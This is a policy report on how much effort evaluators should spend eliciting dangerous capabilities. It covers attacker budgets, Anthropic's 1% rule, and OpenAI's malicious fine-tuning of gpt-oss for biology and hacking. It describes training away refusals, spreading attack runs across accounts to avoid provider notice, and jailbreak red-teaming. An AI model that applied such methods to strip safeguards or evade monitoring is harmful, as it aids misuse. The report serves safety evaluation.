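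The length of the task also matters. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. If the gang's plan includes a week-long task, runs of 50 million tokens are too short, and AISI warns that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. At the same price per token, $20,000 would buy about 100 runs of a billion tokens each, or 20 runs of five billion. An evaluator imitating the gang should therefore set the length of each run to suit the task, then work out how many runs the money allows.

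Calendar time is a constraint too. Bowley reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, citing an AISI paper, that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens took around 10 hours and cost about $80. At that speed, a run of 50 million tokens would take five hours, and the gang would need about sixty running at once, day and night, to finish 2,000 in a week. Sixty simultaneous hacking sessions might attract the model provider's attention. The gang could spread them over many accounts, but that would take some of its time and money.

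Five people working for a week have five person-weeks, and METR's two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning would use up about half of that. The gang also has to choose a victim, run the attack and collect the money, so a fair imitation of it would probably use an existing scaffold with light changes. It would leave out fine-tuning because nobody in the gang knows how to do it. The gang could afford the compute, since $20,000 would rent more than 4,400 GPU-hours at the price Wei and colleagues paid, about 550 times what Wei and colleagues used.

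The resulting budget for one task is about 100 billion tokens, split into runs long enough for the task, with perhaps one or two person-weeks of engineering, no fine-tuning and no specialist in the target's systems. Testing at this budget can cost the evaluator more than the gang has, because the gang needs to break into only one place, while an evaluator who wants to know whether the gang could break in anywhere has to try many tasks. At $20,000 each, the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost $1.42 million. The evaluator could make fewer attempts and extrapolate, but the usual formula for pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of attempts made.

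The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Zhang's tier ranges from $50,000 to $1 million, and nobody knows whether such a group would spend 1% of its money on a model or 50%. The low ends together give 50 runs, and the high ends give 50,000. That thousandfold range is only about ten doublings, and AISI found that each doubling of the tokens in an attempt raises the success rate by about the same amount. An evaluator can therefore test at several budgets within the range and see whether the conclusion changes. If the model fails at all of them, the uncertainty about the group's finances matters much less.

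### A state program with the weights

A state program with a little over $10 million and six months would have about $1 million for the model at the same 10% share. That would cover 100,000 runs at $10 each, fifty times as many as the gang could afford. If the program has the 100 people of an OC4 operation, it also has 2,600 person-weeks, 520 times as many as the gang. Staff time therefore increases much more than the number of runs, and it allows different kinds of work, such as building a realistic copy of the target, collecting training data and having specialists correct the model's mistakes.

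Stolen weights would change the budget again, because the program could fine-tune the model on its own chips as often as it liked. At Wei and colleagues' price, $1 million would pay for about 50 of the same chips for the whole six months. But 10% may be too low a share. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier, so a program that wanted to fine-tune thoroughly might spend most of its money on the model. The evaluator's budget would then go mainly to fine-tuning compute, data and expert hours, and runs would be a small part of it.

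### Where the conversion is weak

The least certain number in both examples is the share of the money spent on the model. The incidents that Zhang's tiers are based on can't supply it, because most of them happened before AI models were of any use to an attacker, and the amounts are for whole operations. The Conti entry, for example, is based on about $6 million, which covers a year of salaries, tools and services for an entire criminal business. An evaluator who spent all of it on elicitation would overstate what Conti could have spent on a model for one attack.

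A fixed share may be the wrong approach for attackers who want money. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 0.1% of runs succeed, the cost per success is $10,000. A gang that expects a ransom of $500,000 has no reason to stop at its planned $20,000 if it can borrow more or use the takings from its last attack. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that large rewards could make very large amounts of computing worthwhile. A fixed sum is more realistic for a terrorist cell with no income.

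Attackers may also use resources they haven't paid for. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker buys login credentials and uses them to steal data. Someone with a company's credentials could also run a model at that company's expense, which a budget in dollars would not include. States can have a similar advantage legitimately. RAND gives the example of an attack method that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the method and uses it repeatedly pays much less each time. Zhang's scheme classes such assets as infrastructure, which is a good reason not to estimate an attacker's elicitation from the money tier alone.

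Money buys some kinds of elicitation more easily than others. AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on two simulated networks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A rich novice can therefore buy longer runs, but would have to hire a specialist to get good training data or to notice that a plausible answer is wrong, and the specialist may refuse or go to the police. In RAND's levels, skill and money rise together, so an evaluator who uses them will include fine-tuning that a rich novice couldn't do and leave out fine-tuning that a poor expert could.

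Prices change too quickly for a token budget to stay valid for long. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, which would put 50 million tokens at up to $250. AISI's average of $10 isn't strictly comparable, because it is for different models and some of its runs may have ended before the limit, but prices have clearly fallen. If the price halves again, the gang can afford 4,000 runs. New models can also be more expensive. Bowley notes that Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model, costs five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. It would be safer for a protocol to fix the attacker's budget in dollars and recalculate the tokens for each model, and again whenever prices change while the model is available.

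The danger a model adds depends on what an attacker already has, so even a correct budget doesn't settle it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the resources the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and equipment. Nearly every actor starts with some rungs in place, and an AI model can supply some of the missing ones. For example, a model's help with centrifuge design could be useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry, but it is worth almost nothing to a person who has neither centrifuges nor uranium.

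The biology results that CSIS cites suggest that an attacker's skills and equipment matter as well as the model. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than non-experts with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. More tokens would probably have improved the written protocols further, but they would not have improved anyone's laboratory skills or equipment. In August 2026 researchers used specialized models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, made nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. They had expert staff, fine-tuned models and DNA synthesis, so the result is much more relevant to a well-equipped laboratory than to a novice with the same model.

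Estimates by Murray and colleagues suggest that AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, without consistently favoring either weak or strong attackers. Testing only for the best-funded attacker may therefore not be enough, because that attacker may not be the one who gains most. These are early results that rely heavily on language models standing in for human experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the results support CSIS's recommendation of a separate protocol for each kind of actor, comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without the model. Each protocol would need its own budget, with the same people, money and time for both sides of the comparison.

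## Should the budget follow the attacker or the developer's own spending?

An evaluator who has estimated what an attacker could spend on a model can spend the same amount, spend more, or ignore the estimate and spend a set share of what the model cost to make. Anthropic started with a set share and later switched to matching attackers. Researchers at Google DeepMind have considered outspending the attacker and think it is probably a poor use of effort.

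### Matching the attacker, or doing more

The best argument for matching the budget to the attacker's resources is that it tests whether a particular kind of attacker could cause harm with the model, which is what a developer or regulator needs to know. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as finding the score a model would probably reach with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or test-time compute "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out".

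A matched test gives an estimate of what attackers could do, but not an upper limit. If an evaluator and an attacker have the same skill and resources and work independently, the attacker will get the better result about half the time. With nine such attackers, the chance that at least one beats the evaluator is 90%, because each of the ten teams is equally likely to come first. This may not matter much if all ten use the same public methods and get nearly the same score. But if a model scores just below a threshold in a matched test, an attacker could well get it above that threshold.

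*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore sets a higher bar, requiring evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to helpful-only models. According to the paper, they are likely to outperform amateurs, but this is less certain for sophisticated attackers. Such attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on elicitation, unless the model offered them something new or a large saving. The attacker's budget is thus hard to estimate in advance because it depends partly on how useful the model is, which the test is meant to find out.

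Shah and colleagues consider a similar standard, in which a conservative evaluator puts in more "quality-weighted" effort than a threat actor probably would. The weighting matters because a specialist can achieve more in an hour than a novice. If a specialist achieves ten times as much, 200 specialist hours outweigh 1,000 novice hours, though any such weight would be a matter of judgement. Shah and colleagues think this approach is "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety", but they leave open what the right amount of elicitation is.

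They don't explain why outdoing the attacker would be too conservative. One plausible reason is that the threshold may already include a safety margin. They describe developers who set their tests to raise an alarm some months, or some amount of "effective compute", before a model reaches the real threshold. (Effective compute measures an improvement by how much extra training compute would have produced it.) Outdoing the attacker as well would guard against some of the same errors twice and take staff away from building safeguards. This reasoning is more convincing for well-funded attackers than for novices, whom a competent team will outdo without trying.

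Shah and colleagues instead make the red team's job easier when testing safeguards, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends. The team might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face a weaker version of them. This takes fewer resources than months of work, but it is hard to know how many months of an attacker's work an advantage is equivalent to.

Another option is to compare results instead of effort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal that the company's red team be better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems applies a similar idea to capability, treating elicitation as good enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. An outside team could check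 this without knowing anyone's budget, but it would need good access to the model.

Under METR's protocol, the compute budget also depends on the task and should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the same work. A task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour would get at least $1,600, which is 160 times the average cost of AISI's runs with 50 million tokens. An attacker who could hire the expert would have little reason to spend more than this on a model, but many attackers can't hire an expert to help with a crime.

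### Anthropic's 1% rule

The clearest example of a proportional rule comes from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined a category of models, ASL-3, that would require stronger security and safeguards. A model was ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, either as it was or after further post-training "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". Post-training meant the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

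The 1% was therefore, strictly speaking, part of the definition of a dangerous model rather than a budget for testers. A model that cost $100 million to train counted as ASL-3 if another $900,000 of work made it dangerous, but not if that took $1.5 million. To show that a model was below the line, testers would in principle have had to spend nearly the full 1% effectively, but the policy's section on testing called only for techniques close to Anthropic's best.

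Anthropic used a share of a model's training cost as a convenient stand-in for an attacker's budget. It wanted to avoid underestimating what a malicious actor could get out of a stolen model, and it expected that someone could almost certainly fine-tune away the model's safety training for less than 1% of its training cost.

Anthropic had other protections against under-elicitation. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level that triggered an alarm and the level it was worried about. It planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If it found that under-elicitation had hidden a deployed model's ability to pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and assess the risk to existing ones.

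Research from the same period gave reason to worry about cheap improvements after training. Shah and colleagues cite Davidson et al. (2023) as an example of how much new techniques can improve a model, even for people without privileged access to it. They also cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, by up to 20 times, using methods such as tools and step-by-step reasoning. Gains like these suggest that spending even 1% of a large training budget could improve a model substantially.

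Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the percentage after about 13 months with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, but it didn't say whether 1% had been too much or too little. The policy's list of changes describes the old rule as using "1% of compute for elicitation", which is narrower than the original wording, because total training cost could also include staff and data. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

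Under the new version, researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that theft was possible, test a version without safety mechanisms, and do at least basic fine-tuning. Anthropic also wanted to allow for techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", excluding those that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to work. Testing and the decision that followed would ideally take about a month, so researchers had to extrapolate from a month or less of testing to as much as a year of work by attackers.

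Version 3.4, from July 2026, sets no elicitation budget. It does give a rough figure for one attacker's resources. A team trying to develop new chemical or biological weapons might have "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programs. Like Magic's figures, this one doesn't commit testers to spending anything.

Government guidance has not set a share of spending for elicitation either. In September 2024, METR suggested that the U.S. AI Safety Institute expand the elicitation guidance in its first draft on misuse risk. The second draft, published in January 2025, compares the evaluators with the threat actor. No developer or government appears to have published a fixed share for elicitation based on post-training spending, as opposed to total training cost.

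### Why use a share at all?

A budget set as a share of the developer's own spending is attractive mainly because the developer knows what it spent. The previous section's estimates of the criminal gang's budget spanned a factor of a thousand, and research is unlikely to narrow that range much. A developer can calculate 1% of its training cost from its own accounts, and an auditor can check the calculation. Goemans and colleagues already want independent reviewers to see documentation of the elicitation process and transcripts of individual runs, and they count audits of a company's quality management as indirect evidence that the company tried hard enough. Such an audit could easily include a spending figure.

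The public would have a harder time checking a budget set as a share of the developer's own spending. Anthropic's 2026 policy allows outside reviewers to publish criticism of its risk reports but requires them to keep details such as a model's cost confidential. A company could therefore announce that it had spent 1% of that cost without revealing the amount. A budget matched to an attacker's resources is also hard to check when a policy gives no figures, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted of Microsoft's.

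A proportional rule also makes use of the developer's skill. The people who trained a model have its weights, the training code and experience of what works, so they are often the best available team for eliciting its abilities. They also have practice, because companies have commercial and research reasons to develop the most effective post-training they can, as Anthropic noted in 2023. The rule would direct some of that effort towards safety tests, but it can't guarantee quality, because a company could meet its quota with junior staff and many repeated runs.

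It might work better to require equal treatment, meaning that the developer gives dangerous-capability tests the same tools, token limits, number of attempts and tuning as the benchmarks it uses to promote the model. If it let the model use 10 million tokens per problem in mathematics but only 500,000 in a hacking test, outsiders could see the difference without knowing what either test cost. The developer could also run its safety-test scaffold on a public software benchmark and compare the score with those of other scaffolds. The EU's duty to match how people will use a model partly achieves this. The weakness is that developers tune their products for skills customers pay for, and an excellent coding scaffold may do little for a virology test.

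The last argument for setting the budget as a share of the developer's own spending is that people will keep improving the model after its release. In 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that better post-training methods were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year. By that estimate, six months of progress would be equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. By spending more before release, the developer can find combinations of existing methods that users would otherwise discover later, although it can't test methods that nobody has invented yet. This argument doesn't depend on any one attacker's budget, because an attacker can copy a technique that somebody else paid to develop.

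### What 1% would buy

One percent of training cost is $1 million for a $100 million run and $10 million for a $1 billion run, but the attacker's budget is the same in both cases. The table compares these amounts with the budgets of the gang and the state program from the previous section, and of a top-priority state operation with RAND's maximum of $1 billion. Each attacker is again assumed to spend 10% of its money on using the model.

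| Attacker | Attacker's budget for the model | Evaluator's budget at 1% of a $100 million run | Evaluator's budget at 1% of a $1 billion run | Training cost at which 1% equals the attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang with $200,000 | $20,000 | 50 times the attacker's | 500 times | $2 million |
| State program with about $10 million | $1 million | Equal | 10 times | $100 million |
| Top-priority state operation with $1 billion | $100 million | One-hundredth | One-tenth | $10 billion |

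The rule sets a budget far larger than the gang's, so evaluators would need to follow a success with a second test at a lower budget, as with the novice under the EU's rules. Even for a model that cost $1 billion, the budget would be far too small to match the top-priority state operation.

Spending that much well would also be difficult. At $10 per run, $10 million buys a million runs. Under METR's protocol, someone has to read the transcripts of runs that fell short of the maximum score and work out whether the model really failed or there was a problem with the task or scaffold. At five minutes each, a million transcripts would take more than 83,000 hours to read, or about 42 years of full-time work. METR thinks it may be possible to automate some of these checks, but in practice much of the money would have to go to fine-tuning, data and experts instead of more runs. METR designed the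 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A budget of $3 million would be 3% of the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.3% of the cost of a $1 billion one.

The opposite problem arises when a capable model is cheap to make. Anthropic's 2024 policy used an estimate that algorithmic progress makes training language models 2.8 times more efficient each year. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls at that rate, a developer could match today's $100 million model for about $36 million next year and $13 million the year after. The 1% budget would fall from $1 million to $360,000 and then to $130,000, even though the model's capability and the attacker stayed the same. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers might pay even less.

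Budgets at the frontier would rise instead. The same policy estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing 4.2 times a year. Spending would probably grow more slowly because chips get cheaper, but at that rate $1 million would become almost $18 million in two years. The first company to reach a dangerous capability would do the most testing, and each later company would do less. That would allocate effort poorly, particularly if one of the later companies publishes its weights.

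### Which spending counts?

When an elicitation budget is a percentage of the developer's spending, the growth of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) has made it more important which spending is used. Suppose a developer spends $95 million on the first large training run and $5 million on post-training. An elicitation budget of $1 million would be 1% of the total or 20% of post-training. If the next model has the same initial run but $100 million of reinforcement learning in post-training, 1% of the total is $1.95 million, while 20% of post-training is $20 million. The first budget nearly doubles and the second grows twentyfold, but nothing about the attacker explains the difference.

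More post-training may leave testers with less to do. If a developer has already trained a model extensively on coding and computer use, much of its hacking ability may show up with a simple scaffold. A model with very little post-training could have far more hidden ability, but it would get the smallest budget if budgets were set as a share of post-training spending. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with enough compute and skill can add the missing reinforcement learning later. For these models, evaluators should base the budget on the training an attacker could add rather than on what the developer spent. OpenAI tried a test of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models.

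A developer would also have some freedom in what it counted as spending, since it could leave out failed runs, small experiments and salaries, or divide the cost of one base model among several products. Under a 1% rule, a company that downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it for $500,000 would have to spend only $5,000 on elicitation if it counted only its own spending. To prevent this, the rule would have to include the cost of the original model, which the company may not know.

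### Using the larger budget

An obvious compromise is to calculate both budgets and use the larger one:

elicitation budget = max(A, s × T),

where A is what the attacker could spend on the model, s is the required share and T is the training cost. If A is $1 million and s is 1%, the $13 million model gets $1 million of elicitation instead of $130,000, and the $1 billion model gets $10 million. Cheap models no longer escape serious testing, and expensive ones still benefit from the developer's resources.

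The compromise also limits the damage from choosing a convenient attacker, a choice the EU's matching duty does little to prevent. With a share as the minimum, describing the attacker as a novice could not push the budget below 1% of the training cost. But someone still has to estimate A, so the larger-budget rule leaves the uncertainty that made a share attractive. If the estimate is too low, the share will still ensure a substantial test for an expensive model, but may not for a cheap one.

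Small developers would bear most of the added cost. A $1 million test is 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion model, nearly 8% of the cost of a $13 million model and half the cost of a $2 million model. The expense may be justified if the cheap model is as dangerous as the expensive one, but it would be wasteful for the many cheap models that are far below a threshold.

Testing in stages could avoid some of this waste. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed evaluators to run easier tests first, and more thorough ones only if the easier tests showed warning signs. The first stage should consist of easy tasks with good elicitation, because a model that fails those is unlikely to manage hard ones. If the first stage used hard tasks with little elicitation, the model might fail only because the evaluator made too little effort, and the evaluator would then cancel the test that could have revealed the mistake.

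The evaluator should also record results at both budgets. If the model succeeds within the attacker's budget, it has crossed the threshold and the evaluator doesn't need to spend the rest. If it fails at both, the evaluator can rule out the capability with some margin. The difficult case is a model that fails at $1 million and succeeds at $10 million. A company could reasonably argue that the attacker couldn't afford $10 million today. The argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, because the attacker can wait until the attack becomes affordable. For a closed model, the company could restrict access later, provided nobody had stolen the weights and the company kept retesting.

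A larger budget doesn't necessarily give a developer the staff and time for thorough elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic moved from retesting every three months to every six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. An attacker may also have resources that a developer can't buy. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that a state could have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train on. They suggest allowing for this by setting thresholds conservatively, which builds a safety margin into the score where extra spending can't make up the difference.

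## What did OpenAI find when it simulated a well-funded attacker?

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained private versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas where it thought misuse might cause severe harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually tested open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

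### The attacker's budget

Wallace and colleagues describe an adversary who knows machine learning, has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect data on harmful tasks, and has a large compute budget, such as one in the millions of dollars. The adversary can do a lot of further training but lacks the expertise and compute to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Seven figures could mean from $1 million to almost $10 million. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4.50 an hour, roughly what Wei and colleagues paid, that is about $9.5 million. An attacker at the top of the range could afford about as much computing as the original run, and would be held back mainly by a lack of expertise. An attacker with $1 million could afford about a tenth as much, which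 is still more than ten times what Anthropic's old 1% rule would have allowed if applied to the computing cost alone.

The study doesn't report the total GPU-hours, staff time or money OpenAI spent. The seven-figure sum describes only the imagined attacker. In response to outside reviewers, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about the attacker but left cost estimates for later. Without a total, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the experiments matched the attacker's compute.

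OpenAI probably had more skill than the attacker it was simulating. It used its most effective internal methods, the training system behind its own reasoning models, and datasets that outsiders don't have. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

That matters because a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice couldn't carry out this training but could download a model that someone else had trained and published, so the simulated attacker gives a generous upper bound on the help a novice could get. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Some of them could spend far more than seven figures, so the same budget leaves a much smaller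 safety margin.

### Biology

OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI also trained it with specialist data and practice using a web browser to improve its performance in biology.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts, with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers:

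| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About the same |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About the same as the best |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above the best |
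| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% for hands-on knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, and every model beat 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts. The one-point lead over o3 is also unreliable. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, but in the model card's results for the release version, o3 came first on that test too.

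SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. On the long written answers, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. An attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget could probably have obtained a large share of this improvement, because people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models and a browser is a fairly ordinary part of a scaffold.

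Extra computing at test time helped less. Scores did not rise when OpenAI had several copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer.

OpenAI also looked for signs that its data filtering had hidden some of gpt-oss's ability. Before training the model, it had removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, after training both to stop refusing, and found similar biology scores. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker would not get quick gains by adding biology data, but they did not try such training and say it might have raised their scores.

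### Hacking

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking challenges and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The model's score on that set rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. It remained below o3's score, by three points in the release version.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints sometimes helped, but the model card reports no successes even with hints.

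The changes that had helped in biology made little difference in hacking. The original model never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, it didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress in only 4%. The model mostly failed because it misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so the team wasn't surprised that training on a few hundred more puzzles did little to fix these habits.

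The team also tried other methods. It trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

### Who could make 367 attempts?

An attacker can also simply keep trying. OpenAI's standard score was pass@12. To estimate how many attempts it would take to solve 75% of the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

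pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The study doesn't give the fitted values, but the resulting estimate is 367 attempts, about 30 times as many as in the standard score.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. The curve always approaches 100%, which assumes that the model could eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of them are too hard for the model, it would never reach 75%, however many attempts it made.

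They suggest that well-resourced attackers could make this many attempts where nobody is watching, for instance when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. On a live system, hundreds of failures would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden.

The cost suggests that the first group is larger than "well-resourced" implies. The model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If each attempt used one chip for an hour at $4.50, 367 attempts would cost about $1,650 per challenge. A lone professional at RAND's second level, with up to $10,000, could pay for that and, because the weights are public, could run the model without a provider noticing.

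### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it didn't adopt was to use better scaffolding across all the tests, by sampling several answers and choosing the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further improvement from it.

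METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counted five of its six urgent ones as implemented. Two of the changes directly concern elicitation. OpenAI added training data closer to the protocol-debugging test, where the model was furthest from the experts, and separately reported the model's performance with only its refusals removed. METR considered the sixth urgent recommendation, to set clear criteria for reaching High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them.

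The review was deliberately limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download weights that cost many times their own budget to produce.

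### Why the gain could be larger for another attacker

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even with this fine-tuning. This is good evidence about the methods OpenAI tried on this model, but weaker evidence about what other attackers could do, partly because of limits that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI's training data for the simulation was fairly small and had gaps. It included many cryptography puzzles but none of the undisclosed flaws in real software that a state could train on. The scaffolds were also basic, whereas earlier research had improved results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task to other copies of a model.

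OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, which also left less for an attacker to add, so the gain could be larger for a model with little post-training. Wei and colleagues improved their model far more with $36 of computing, although their puzzles were easier and much of the gain came from retries.

Some of the tests could not have detected a small improvement. The confidence intervals on the hacking tests were several points wide. On the cyber ranges, where every model scored zero without hints, real progress might not have shown up. OpenAI made 30 attempts, and a model that succeeds one time in 50 would fail all 30 more than half the time.

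The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. OpenAI didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

That conclusion is about added risk, however, so it can change even if the model doesn't. OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which it generally beat on SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little risk and still bring open-weight models past a dangerous threshold, so developers also need to consider the absolute level of risk.

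### Have others repeated the exercise?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Developers haven't consistently done this testing. The framework also lists changes that OpenAI's study did not cover, such as merging a model with others or editing its weights directly.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, about a quarter the size of gpt-oss-120b. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. It gave the model two basic tools and ten 15-minute attempts at each hacking challenge. The model solved 10 of 40 public challenges, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely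 to increase the risk meaningfully.

Meta's assumption is hard to defend for a model that anyone can download, because one expert could fine-tune it and share the result. The report also covers help for high-skill actors seeking biological weapons, some of whom could presumably hire a machine-learning engineer. Meta acknowledges that fine-tuning would make the assessment more complete and plans to try it in future.

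Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closer to repeating OpenAI's exercise when it released its Inkling model in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities and had four outside organizations test the model. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with refusals suppressed, but gives no budget or scores for them and doesn't mention extra training in biology or hacking.

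Inkling costs more to fine-tune than gpt-oss because it has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs several high-end chips to run. But Thinking Machines also offers the model through Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service. OpenAI assumed an attacker with their own strong training infrastructure. An attacker can now rent some of that infrastructure, although a hosted service can monitor for misuse.

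Government institutes have tested several open-weight models without trying to imitate a well-funded attacker. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network, at an estimated $46 per run for GLM-5.2, or $460 in all. An attacker with $1 million could spend more than 2,000 times as much. AISI did no elicitation specific to these models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI's small gains in hacking make a slight underestimate plausible, but only fine-tuning the models would show whether the gap is that small.

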